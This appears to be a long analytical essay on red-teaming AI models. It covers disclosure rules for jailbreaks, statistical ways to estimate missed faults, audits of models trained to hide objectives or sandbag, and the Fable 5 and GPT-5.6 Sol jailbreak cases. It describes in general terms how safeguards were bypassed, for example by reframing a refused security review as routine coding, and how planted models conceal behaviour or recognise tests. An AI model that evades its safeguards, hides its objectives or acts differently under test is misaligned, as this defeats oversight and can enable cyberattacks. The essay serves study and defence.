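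The case for secrecy is that a working jailbreak could help someone build a weapon if it became public before the company fixed it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this. Secrecy may need to last longer than it does for software, because the method may still work on other companies' models, or in an altered form on the repaired one. But this justifies withholding the prompt and the dangerous answers, not keeping a researcher from saying, after a fix, that a universal jailbreak existed and that the company took six weeks to stop it.

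Researchers and software companies settled a similar dispute with coordinated disclosure, in which the finder of a flaw stays silent for a limited period while the company prepares a fix. Under an older version of OpenAI's security bounty rules, for example, the company aimed to authorise publication within 90 days. Anthropic's security policy also supports publication at an agreed time, and lets researchers tell other organisations about similar flaws in their services. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that the confidentiality agreements for jailbreaks don't clearly allow researchers to tell other companies about an attack, even when it works on those companies' models too.

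In November 2026, Anthropic announced in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* that it would wait 30 days instead of 90 before publishing serious flaws it finds in other people's software. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*, the change applies to flaws Anthropic reports from January 2027, and not generally to those that outsiders report to Anthropic. One of Anthropic's reasons is that when one AI model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too.

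Keeping a jailbreak secret protects people only until attackers find it themselves, which weakens the case for indefinite secrecy. FAR.AI's random search broke Grok 4.5 dozens of times with mostly public techniques, so criminals could presumably find some of the same jailbreaks. But a fixed disclosure deadline would be harder to defend for a jailbreak than for a software flaw, because the company may not have a complete fix by then.

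Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a different objection from Google, that fixing such issues "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", which the company considers a poor fit for a disclosure programme. They reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples. Both claims may be true, since a company can block a known class quickly and still need years to make the model robust. But slow repairs are a better reason to avoid promising a quick fix than to refuse detailed reports. A company that knows about a weakness can watch for people exploiting it or limit access to the model in the meantime.

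Barton-Cooper and Gleave also suspect that companies ignore reports because a written record could help someone sue them later. Legal scholars have warned about this incentive, but there is no direct evidence that it explains any particular company's silence, and outsiders can't tell deliberate silence from a badly organised inbox.

For now, they propose that confidentiality agreements cover full prompts and harmful answers but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay. Researchers should also be free to warn governments and other affected companies. Each company should publish its grading criteria and accept reports all year, ideally with an appeal to an independent expert. None of this would require a company to reveal how to attack its models, and secrecy may already be driving away useful testers. One Hacker News user wrote that OpenAI's biology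 bounty was well within their interests, but that signing the confidentiality agreement was "a lot to ask".

In the longer run, they want an independent organisation to receive reports, grade them, notify every affected company at once and publish figures on how often jailbreaks occur and how long companies take to fix them. Companies already share some information under an agreement arranged by their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, but outsiders can't tell how much they use it. The proposed organisation would be modelled on the CERT Coordination Center at the Software Engineering Institute, which has coordinated repairs of software vulnerabilities between companies since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from six American universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the center's existing process. Researchers can use it to report a jailbreak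 without first joining a company's private programme, but the project is at an early stage, and companies can choose not to take part.

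## Estimating how much testing has missed

Even if testers reported every fault they found, a developer would still have to guess how many they had missed. At least five methods can estimate this number from a test record. Most take only a line of arithmetic, but each relies on an assumption that AI testing tends to violate.

### When testers find nothing

Suppose attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np is about 3. If all n attempts fail, the 95% upper bound on p is therefore about 3/n. If p were higher, the tester would have had more than a 95% chance of at least one success.

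None of FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks on Claude Fable 5 was a universal jailbreak. If all the attacks count as draws from one pool, the success rate per attack could still be as high as 0.2%. Taken separately, the program's 1,000 attacks and the expert's 500 give upper bounds of 0.3% and 0.6%. The program chose from more than 100 million combinations of 67 techniques, so if each combination was equally likely to be chosen, its result is compatible with about 300,000 universal jailbreaks among them.

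The same rule works for time. If a red team finds nothing in, say, 1,000 hours, the true rate could be as high as three jailbreaks per 1,000 hours. Equally skilled outsiders who spend 100,000 hours on the released model could then find up to 300, though they might also find none.

The bound applies only to attempts drawn in the same way, so it doesn't cover attackers who adapt or invent new techniques. The attempts also have to be independent. FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks share 67 techniques, so for estimating whether a different technique would work, n is closer to 67 than to 1,500. That raises the bound to about 4.5%, even if we assume the 67 are a random sample of all techniques, which they aren't. The bound also assumes that the judge recognises every successful attack. If the judge misses half of them, the bound doubles.

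### When two teams find the same faults

To estimate how many fish live in a lake, ecologists catch some, mark them, put them back and catch some more. If a third of the second catch has marks, the first catch was probably about a third of all the fish. The same reasoning works for two teams that test one model separately. If the first team finds n₁ faults, the second finds n₂, and m faults are on both lists, the estimated total is n₁ × n₂ / m.

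In an invented example, two teams look for faults in the same system. One finds 40 and the other 30, with 12 in common. The second team found 12 of the first team's 40, or 30%. If its 30 faults are also 30% of all the faults, the total is about 100. The teams have found 58 between them, so about 42 remain undiscovered. With numbers this small, luck affects the estimate. If there really were 100 faults, the overlap could easily be anywhere from 8 to 16, which would give estimates from 150 down to 75.

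For Anderson's imaginary Windows, if two teams find 10,000 bugs each, with 100 in common, the formula gives the correct total of a million. But Anderson assumed that every bug was equally hard to find. Two red teams that have read the same papers will both find the well-known jailbreaks and miss most of the others. Suppose a model has 60 easy faults, each with a 50% chance of being found by a given team, and 1,000 hard ones, each with a 1% chance. Each team will find about 40 faults, of which about 15 will be on both lists. The formula then gives a total of 107, although the model has 1,060 faults.

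Shared habits make the estimate too low, so it is safer to read "about 100" as "at least 100". But the estimate will be far too high if a developer gives biology to one team and hacking to the other, because their findings will barely overlap. It will also be too high if nobody notices that two differently worded reports describe the same fault.

In *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) list two common criticisms of in-house red teams: their members are too alike, and they rely on the developer's own categories of harm. The nonprofit Humane Intelligence tried to improve on this with three public exercises in late 2024. One enrolled 457 people from across the United States, who tried, among other things, to make a meal planner give harmful advice. Another covered nine countries and languages. The other was held at a cybersecurity conference, with two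 teams of testers picked from the 30 best performers in the American exercise.

Two teams at one event nearly fit the formula, but Kennedy and colleagues do not report the number of faults that both teams found. Drawing both teams from the top scorers in one contest probably also made them more alike than two random groups from the original 457 would have been.

### When a fault appears only once

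A single set of reports also contains evidence about what is missing from it. If the reports are put in random order, the last one describes a new fault only if that fault appears nowhere else in the set. The share of reports whose fault appears only once therefore estimates the chance that the next report will describe a new fault. This is the Good-Turing estimator, f₁/n, where f₁ is the number of faults seen exactly once and n is the number of reports. Alan Turing developed it while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War.

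If 15 of 200 reports (invented numbers) describe a fault that nobody else reported, the next report has about a 7.5% chance of describing a new fault. The developer can expect to read about 13 more reports to find one.

The 7.5% is a share of future reports, not of faults. A couple of dozen uncommon faults or thousands of very rare ones could account for it. Chao1, a standard formula from ecology, also uses f₂, the number of faults seen exactly twice, and estimates that at least f₁²/(2f₂) faults remain unseen. If five faults appeared exactly twice, the estimate is at least 225/10, or about 23.

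*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied these methods to fuzzing, in which a program feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to software and checks for crashes. It treats each input as an animal caught by an ecologist, and each route through the code as a species. This gives a tester who has seen no crashes a better alternative to the 3/n rule. Any input that would cause a crash must belong to a species that the fuzzer hasn't reached yet, so the chance of finding a new species is an upper bound on the chance of finding a crash. Böhme tested the estimators on six security-critical programs, over a total of 8.2 months of fuzzing, and found the estimates reasonably accurate. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes how to extrapolate the remaining risk to a longer campaign.

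The estimate covers only what the search could have reached. Böhme points out that a net doesn't catch species smaller than its mesh, and a light trap doesn't attract species that ignore light. Similarly, a red team that writes only in English can reduce f₁, the number of failures seen exactly once, to zero and still learn nothing about failures in Swahili.

The chance of catching each species also has to stay roughly constant, but modern fuzzers, like human testers, learn from their finds and look for more nearby. Böhme's 2018 results were encouraging even for such a fuzzer. But *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) concluded that the usual estimators substantially understate the risk when the search adapts. An engineer who trusted them might stop a campaign that needed to run orders of magnitude longer.

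Estimates of the total number of species in a program have had similar problems. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, note that estimates of how much code a fuzzer could reach tend to be too low. They plan to compare adaptive fuzzers with purely random ones, and to use artificial programs whose true total is known, to see whether waiting until f₁ equals f₂ solves the problem. The second check would be impossible on a language model, because nobody knows its true total.

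For AI, the way organisers reward testers may matter even more. The 2025 agent competition gave prizes for the total number of successes, which encouraged entrants to submit copies. If one entrant adds 800 copies of a known trick to the 200 reports in the invented example, the estimate drops from 7.5% to 1.5%, even though the copies reveal no new faults. A bounty that pays only for the first report of each fault raises the estimate instead. People who find a known fault have little reason to report it, so nearly every fault appears only once and the estimate approaches 100%.

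### Why each new find costs more

Large differences in how hard faults are to find also affect how much computing power further testing needs. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, analysed more than four years of processor time spent on almost 300 open-source programs. Doubling the number of machines let a fuzzer find the same bugs in half the time, but finding additional bugs in the same time took exponentially more machines, perhaps twice as many for each new bug. The researchers didn't run all those machines. They rescaled the times in their records and assumed that the machines could cooperate without overhead, so finding new bugs probably takes even more machines than they estimated.

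In one hypothetical example, Google no longer finds new bugs when it runs a fuzzer on 25,000 machines for a month. It moves to 2.5 million machines, finds five critical bugs and fixes them. An attacker running the same fuzzer on 250 million machines would then find at most about five more in a month.

That is good news for a defender who has searched much harder than anyone else, and it suggests that a long gap between finds is more reassuring than it would be if all bugs were equally hard to find, as Anderson assumes. But the attacker in this example has the same fuzzer as the defender. Someone with a new technique starts again with the faults that are easy to find that way. A developer can therefore use Böhme and Falk's result to decide when to stop using a method, but not necessarily when to stop testing.

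### Planting faults to see who finds them

A developer can also estimate how many faults testers have missed by planting some in the model itself. Suppose it plants 20 faults without telling the testers what they are, and the testers find 15 of them along with 30 natural faults. They caught 75% of the planted faults. If they also caught 75% of the natural ones, there were 40 natural faults and 10 have yet to be found. In general, the estimated number of natural faults is r × K/k, where r is the number of natural faults found, K the number planted and k the number of planted faults found.

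*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known experiment of this kind with a language model. The researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers earned rewards, and to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three identified it.

Three of the four teams succeeded, but with so few teams the underlying success rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 99%. All four teams also examined the same model, so the experiment measured only how often people find one particular fault. In a later game by Taylor, Black and colleagues, testers who could only send requests to the models failed to identify the ones that deliberately underperformed in tests.

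Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (*AuditBench*, 2026) extended the idea to 56 models. They planted one of 14 behaviours in each, such as flattering users, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia in policy discussions. They did this by training the model on either example conversations or documents that described the behaviour, and then used one of two methods to train it not to confess.

The investigator, an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model and made ten guesses about its planted behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with only a chat interface, and in 58% with the best additional tool, which generated varied texts for the model to continue.

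The agent's success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. If a similar audit of a real model found ten natural faults, the first rate would imply a total of about 20 and the second about 45. Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which of their models is the best guide to future ones, so there is no good reason to prefer either total.

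The most effective tool also depended on the behaviour, so a single detection rate hides differences between tools. In 41 of 64 runs, an agent that could read results from Petri, an automated auditor that develops short instructions into long test conversations, recognised a model that deferred to mistaken users. An agent that could only chat with the model recognised it in 17. The chatting agent did better with a model that withheld information to protect animals, recognising it in 60 of 64 runs, compared with 37 for the agent with Petri's results.

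Sometimes the agent had the evidence and misread it. One model had a planted tendency to become more excitable as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for flattery. A red team could easily make a similar mistake and have a record of a failure that it never recognised.

### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

Planted faults may be too easy to find, for several reasons. Sheshadri and colleagues note that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small and fairly readable part of it, whereas a natural fault may be more diffuse. The training material can also leave clues. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes models that researchers trained to believe false facts. Asking such a model whether it had any surprising beliefs often exposed the planted one, because of quirks in the training documents.

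*How to train your model organism* (2026) examines models with planted biases about race, gender or age, and finds that an auditor's success correlated strongly (0.79) with how readily a model expressed its bias. A high detection rate may therefore mainly show that the planted models talked about their faults. A natural bias that affects a model's decisions but never comes up in conversation could be much harder to find.

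Some planted faults may be too hard to find, though. Researchers train the models in these experiments to hide what they are doing, but most natural faults are not hidden. For example, a chatbot that invents legal cases will do so for anyone who asks for legal cases.

The auditors also know there is a hidden behaviour to find, so they will keep looking until they have a candidate, whereas a team checking an ordinary product can stop when its scheduled time runs out. Planted faults also can't include kinds that nobody has thought of. They are therefore most useful for comparing methods or identifying one that doesn't work at all. I would not use the detection rate to estimate how many natural faults were missed unless the planted faults were of the same kind.

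### Forecasting from near misses

A language model's answer depends partly on chance, so a request that it refuses 9,999 times may work on the next try. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these near misses to predict failures that a small test is unlikely to reveal. Their method has four steps:

1. For each test request, estimate the probability p that the model produces a particular harmful output. They do this either from the probabilities that the model assigns to its words or by sampling many answers.
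2. Keep the ten requests with the highest probabilities.
3. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and fit a straight line, log(1/n) = aψ + b, where 1/n is the share of requests that score at least ψ.
4. Extend the line to a larger n, to predict the worst request among that many.

To see what the line implies, suppose the worst of 100 requests succeeds once in a million tries (10⁻⁶), and the worst of 1,000 succeeds once in 10,000 tries (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third with every tenfold increase in requests, the worst of 10,000 will succeed about once in 460 tries and the worst of 100,000 about once in 60, even though no request in the original test would have looked alarming.

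To check the forecasts, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They gave the method between 100 and 1,000 requests at a time and compared its predictions with the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others. The predicted probability was off by a factor of about 50 on average, but within a factor of ten 72% of the time. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so the average error was under two percentage points. A simpler comparison method was off by a factor of about 250.

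Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high, because they falsely reassure the developer. The paper's method forecast too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. A smaller, more realistic test checked whole answers for useful instructions. In that test, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst request would succeed on more than half its tries.

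The researchers also tested the method on requests with no attacker. They wrote 100,000 sets of instructions, like those a business might use to make a model a sales or medical assistant, and asked the model multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by about five percentage points on average. The method therefore looks promising for forecasting failures that nobody is trying to cause, although a model's answer to a multiple-choice question may differ from what it would actually do.

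The 3/n rule looks even weaker given their finding that many small probabilities can add up to a high chance of at least one harmful answer, even when no single request reliably produces one. A developer who checks only for requests that produce harmful answers most of the time would miss this risk.

The forecasts assume that future requests come from the same source as the test requests, and that attackers don't adapt. Jones and colleagues acknowledge both limits. They also extrapolated by a factor of at most about a thousand, whereas a popular service handles billions of requests. They expect the trend to continue that far, but nobody has checked. The method also needs a named behaviour to measure, so it can't forecast a kind of failure that nobody has thought of.

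Test requests can't be treated as coming from the same source as real ones if the model can tell them apart, because it may behave differently in tests. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) measures this problem for Petri and tests a partial remedy. Before each turn, the auditor drafts and revises several possible actions, and a copy of the model under test picks the one that looks most like real use. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share of realism comparisons that audits won rose from 10% to 26%, and the model mentioned less often that it might be in a test. The method also improved realism for three other models. Still, a 26% win rate doesn't justify treating audits as samples of real use, and a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

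### What counts as one failure

Every estimate that uses a number of faults depends on when two reports describe the same one. In this invented example, the reports and the teams stay the same and only the counting rule changes:

| Counted by | Seen once in 200 reports | Chance that the next report is new | First team, second team, both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | 180 | 90% | 120, 80, 1 | 9,600 |
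| Technique | 15 | 7.5% | 40, 30, 12 | 100 |
| Underlying cause | 2 | 1% | 8, 6, 5 | about 10 |

The two teams have found about 2%, 58% or 94% of the faults, depending on the rule. A developer could cite 94% and a critic 2% without either misreporting anything.

The problem exists in software too. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) describes a program with a branch that few inputs reach. On the hundredth run, an input finally enters the branch and passes through about a thousand pieces of code that no earlier run had touched. The number of pieces seen only once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and the Good-Turing estimate jumps from 0.04 to 10.21, although a probability can't exceed 1. Counting the runs that contain something seen only once gives three in 100, for an estimate of 0.03. On real programs, this method cut the typical error to a fifth.

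AI testers could make the same correction. In one long conversation, an agent may violate its instructions 30 times because of a single early mistake. If testers counted conversations instead of violations, they would count that mistake only once.

Software testers at least have tools that record which code an input reached. Böhme's framework also requires the same input to belong to the same species every time, which a language model's random choices prevent. He suggests treating those choices as part of the input, but then a prompt that causes a failure once in 100 tries counts as 100 different inputs, only one of which fails. Jones and colleagues avoid this in one of their measures by counting a request only if its probability of causing a failure is above a chosen threshold, so the number of failures depends on the threshold.

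For a developer, the most useful rule is probably to count two reports as the same fault if one repair stops both, because the number of repairs needed determines how much work remains. But a repair may stop some versions of an attack and not others, and the developer can't apply the rule until a repair exists. Until then, counting by technique is a reasonable substitute, as long as the developer sets the categories before seeing the results. Counting by wording mostly measures how many ways there are to write a sentence, although it may be the right measure for a classifier that a small change of wording can defeat.

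### What developers would have to publish

To apply the overlap method, outsiders need to know how many faults each team found and how many the teams found in common. With three or more teams, a table showing which teams found each fault would be better. The table can identify faults by code number instead of describing them. Outsiders also need to know what each team was allowed to test, what access and tools it had, and whether the teams shared their findings. Otherwise they can't tell whether the overlap is small because there are many faults or because the teams divided up the work.

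To use the Good-Turing method, an analyst needs the total number of valid reports, including duplicates, and the numbers of faults reported exactly once and twice. The analyst also needs to know how the developer chose and paid the testers, and whether the testers knew about earlier finds. Published totals of attempts and successes, like those from the 2025 agent competition, are not enough because they don't show how many successes exploited the same fault.

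Both methods need the model to stay the same during the test. If the developer fixes each fault as soon as somebody reports it, nobody else can find it, so it will look rare. A developer could avoid this by giving testers a frozen copy while it fixes the public version.

A developer could publish a line such as "200 valid reports of 60 faults, 15 seen once and five seen twice, counted by technique", with a page on the rules, without helping attackers. The cheapest improvement would be for bounty programs to record duplicate reports and pay a little for them. They would have to limit the payments per person, or participants would mass-produce copies, as they did with the $50 prompts at DEF CON.

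## Jailbreaks found after the tests were passed

Developers rarely publish the counts needed for those estimates. They usually announce whether their testers found a universal jailbreak, and outsiders sometimes report jailbreaks later. Comparing the announcements with the later reports gives a rougher check on testing. The comparison works best when both groups look for the same kind of jailbreak, with similar access, in the same version of the system, but those conditions are seldom met.

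### Constitutional Classifiers in 2025

In early 2025, Anthropic tested a defence called Constitutional Classifiers. The developer writes a "constitution", a list of rules defining allowed and forbidden content, and uses it to produce training examples for safety classifiers. Red-teamers attacked the system for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic then opened a public challenge, in which participants found one.

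Testers had searched for thousands of hours without success, but there was still something to find. The public's later success doesn't show that it searched better than the first testers, since a few thousand more hours can turn up a jailbreak that the first few thousand missed.

Anthropic continued to use the method. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company revised a later classifier by rewriting that classifier's constitution, producing new training data and retraining it.

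### What testers reported about Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. It gave Mythos 5, with its cyber safeguards lifted, to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work. Fable 5 is the public version, and its classifiers detect requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry and pass them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

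Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), reported that an external bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. It defined a universal jailbreak as any prompt, script or harness (the software around a model) that lets a user interact with the model as if it had no safeguards. One outside partner sent harmful requests about planning cyberattacks, writing exploits and evading defences, with and without 30 public jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none. Other outside teams also found no universal jailbreak for long agentic tasks, but the UK AI Security Institute had "made progress towards one" in a brief test. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* puts total testing, including by internal teams and the US government, at thousands of hours.

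The institute's partial success makes the count of zero less reassuring, because a team that gets partway in a short test might get further in a longer one. The testing hours were also few compared with the use that followed. Anthropic says hundreds of millions of people had access to the model. If one person in every 100,000 spent an hour trying to break it, 100 million people would match the bounty's 1,000 hours.

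The first public claim of a jailbreak came shortly after the launch. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a well-known jailbreaker who goes by Pliny the Liberator published screenshots of answers on hacking, chemistry and explosives. Anthropic replied that Fable 5 hadn't produced some of these answers and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. It also said that Pliny had got the model to continue after it refused, which is possible with nearly all language models, but had not bypassed the separate classifiers that guard against the worst uses.

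The distinction is reasonable, since developers add classifiers expecting a model's refusals to fail sometimes. But Anthropic was judging a claim against its own product, and nobody else seems to have checked the answers. The claim is weak evidence that testers missed anything serious.

### Amazon's report and the government's order

The next claim had much larger consequences. Researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

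The security expert Katie Moussouris, whom Willison (2026) quotes on his software blog, described how the researchers did it. They used open-source code with publicly known vulnerabilities and new code with vulnerabilities they had planted. Fable 5 refused a direct request for a security review but helped when the researchers presented the task as routine programming work. They then turned its output into scripts for testing the repairs through a manual process with several steps.

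On June 12, three days after the launch, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including the company's foreign employees. Anthropic could not immediately and reliably check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The government's account comes mostly from press reports. According to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials that the researchers had obtained information useful for cyberattacks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then sent the order, citing national security. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had reported a jailbreak, and that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix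 it or withdraw the model. "Dario refused," he wrote. He thought it inconsistent for a company that presents itself as careful about safety to dismiss the jailbreak as minor.

Anthropic said that the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. without specific details of the concern, and that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The company had reviewed a report it believed to be the basis of the order, and said other public models could find the same vulnerabilities without a jailbreak. It argued that if a finding like this justified a recall, nearly all new releases by leading developers would have to stop. A source familiar with the company told Fortune that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply and had received no earlier warning of a threat to national security.

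Sacks and Anthropic therefore disagree about whether the company had a fair chance to fix the fault first. Both accounts could be partly true. IBTimes UK reports that Amodei argued in several calls with senior officials that the bypass was narrow. The officials may have asked for a fix without giving him the evidence or warning him of an order.

Amazon's motives are also unclear. It had committed $13 billion to Anthropic and supplies much of Anthropic's computing, but the two compete for business customers. It is not clear whether the government asked for the tests. An Amazon spokesperson said only that governments often ask Amazon about security risks.

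Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, identified the same vulnerabilities. All eight models Anthropic tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic trained a new classifier against the technique. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. Anthropic says the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong.

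### Whether a narrow jailbreak counts as a miss

Anthropic distinguishes minor jailbreaks from narrow harmful ones and universal ones. Its classifiers deliberately block many probably harmless requests to leave a safety margin around the dangerous ones. A minor jailbreak gets an answer to a request within that margin, while the other two kinds obtain dangerous help. On June 30, Anthropic considered all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by then to be minor.

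Nobody had shown by then that the testers had missed a universal jailbreak, but outsiders had found a lesser one within three days. The testers may already have known about it, since Anthropic's launch announcement did not say how many lesser jailbreaks they had found, or of what kinds. If Amazon's technique was already in their records, the testing worked and Anthropic decided that fixing it could wait.

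Anthropic had warned at launch that it was probably impossible to prevent even universal jailbreaks completely. In its statement on the order, it added that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrower ones. This is almost certainly right, so a narrow jailbreak shouldn't have surprised anyone. But the warning doesn't help to decide whether the jailbreak Amazon had found was trivial or very damaging, because it would be true in either case.

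The comparison with other models is a better argument. If Haiku 4.5 can write the same demonstration, an attacker gained nothing by getting it from Fable 5. However, the comparison covers only the answers Amazon obtained. The researchers worked with known and planted vulnerabilities, which weaker models could also find. More worryingly, the same technique might have made Fable 5 find vulnerabilities that only a model of its class can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such capability, but did not report trying it on harder code.

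Anthropic's own rules also leave room for disagreement. In a later post, Anthropic explains that it doesn't try to stop Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can find, because defenders need this help, but that it does want to block the automatic generation of exploits. Most of what Amazon obtained falls in the first category, but the exploit demonstration seems closer to the second, even if every other model could write it. A script that checks whether a repair works may have to attempt the attack that the repair should stop, so the same code can be used to test the repair or to carry out the attack.

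I think Anthropic has the stronger argument about the recall, because nobody has publicly shown that the jailbreak gave anyone a new capability. Moussouris, who considers the order harmful to US cyber defence, doubts that the finding was a jailbreak at all. But the government had less evidence on June 12 than Anthropic published on June 30, and someone may extend a narrow jailbreak into a broader one.

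For Fable 5.1, the successor it released in September, Anthropic used a different measure. It reported no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak, the top level of the scale it had drafted after the recall. This is more informative than a yes or no on universal jailbreaks if Anthropic also publishes what it found at the lower levels. On its own, it doesn't rule out a jailbreak one level down, which would still be serious by the scale's definition.

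### GPT-5.6 Sol before and after release

With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the order of events was reversed. Testers found universal jailbreaks before the public release, and a later search found none.

OpenAI first gave the model to a small group of partners on June 26, 2026. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, the US government had asked for a staggered release, reportedly because of concerns about hacking similar to those about Fable 5. OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9.

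Before the release, OpenAI spent more than 700,000 hours of computing on automated searches for universal jailbreaks, measured in hours on an A100, a common AI chip. One such chip would need about 80 years. OpenAI defines a universal jailbreak as one that succeeds across many different prohibited requests without a redesign for each. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports how well the best one worked on CyberGym, a benchmark that asks a model to reproduce known software vulnerabilities:

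- With blocking turned off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks using the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced its abilities.
- With the safeguards on, the jailbreak got 10% of the tasks solved.
- After OpenAI's repairs, it got none solved.

OpenAI had already published these numbers with the June preview, in a section on safeguards that did not mention outside red-teaming. Four private firms had been testing since June 3, and the July card adds that OpenAI mitigated all their findings before launch.

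The July card also describes several rounds of testing by the UK institute, which had found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round up to that point. Some let the model complete long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits. The testers often needed only hours to find a jailbreak, and the jailbroken model seemed to keep its abilities on public hacking benchmarks. OpenAI changed the system in response to each set of findings. By launch, it had worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks, but the institute expected more testing to find similar ones.

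This account comes from OpenAI, and the institute (AISI) had posted no report of its own on the model's safeguards by late October. But the card is unflattering to OpenAI, which makes the main finding easier to believe.

FAR.AI's search, which it published on July 29, found no universal jailbreak for the same model. The two results are compatible because the tests were so different:

| | UK AI Security Institute | FAR.AI |
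|---|---|---|
| Date | rounds before the July 9 launch | results on July 29 |
| Information about the safeguards | the safety monitor's reasoning, the exact policy and live classifier labels | the model's answers |
| Attacks | new ones in each round, after OpenAI's changes | 1,500 fixed combinations |
| What counted | broad jailbreaks, including some for long agentic tasks | success on 75% of requests in one area |
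| Result | universal jailbreaks in every round | none |

The institute's access was a large advantage. Its testers could see which classifier had reacted and read why the monitor objected, whereas an ordinary attacker has to guess from refusals. The hours they needed therefore say little about how long an outsider would take. (Outsiders do get some of this information from certain products. Anthropic notifies Fable 5's users when a classifier blocks a request.)

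Testers found jailbreaks before OpenAI's repairs and FAR.AI found none afterwards, but this doesn't show that the repairs worked, because FAR.AI's attacks might have failed against the unrepaired system too. To measure the effect of the repairs, somebody would have to run the same attacks on both versions, or give the institute's team the same access to the final system and see how long it took them to find a jailbreak. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* says that FAR.AI's result does not certify a model as secure.

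Something similar had happened with the previous model, GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for it. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step agent tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version.

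OpenAI focuses on universal jailbreaks because a serious cyberattack with an AI agent takes dozens to hundreds of steps. Its monitoring system caught 80.6% of a deliberately difficult set of cyber examples. If each step were an independent trial, an attacker with a 19.4% chance of getting past the monitor at each of ten steps would get through all ten about once in 13 million attempts. A universal jailbreak removes this protection because one method can get past the monitor at every step, so missing one could matter much more than missing a narrow jailbreak.

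By that measure, the testers found more serious problems in GPT-5.6 Sol than Amazon found in Fable 5, yet the government recalled only Fable 5. One reason to treat the cases differently is that testers with special access found Sol's jailbreaks before launch, and OpenAI worked on them before the public could use the model, while Amazon's researchers found theirs in a product already on sale. Still, the contrast shows that the announcement of "a jailbreak" is a poor guide to the danger. It also gives developers a reason to test less or publish less, because a company that publishes what its testers found may look less safe than one that tests less. A July claim that a single jailbreak works on all models remains unverified and doesn't change the comparison.

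Neither case provides enough information to calculate what percentage of universal jailbreaks the testers found. For Sol, the later search found no universal jailbreaks beyond those the testers already knew. For Fable 5, neither the testers nor FAR.AI found any. The testers may have missed few universal jailbreaks in either model, or outsiders may have searched too little or kept what they found secret.

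### How far the fixes reach

Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 blocks the technique from Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, but an attacker who keeps trying may still get through. If each attempt had a 1% chance and attempts were independent, 69 attempts would give an even chance of at least one success, and 300 would give about 95%. The classifier probably doesn't have to be perfect, though. Anthropic says the few answers that get through may not contain enough detail to help an attacker, and its monitoring should detect someone who triggers the classifier hundreds of times.

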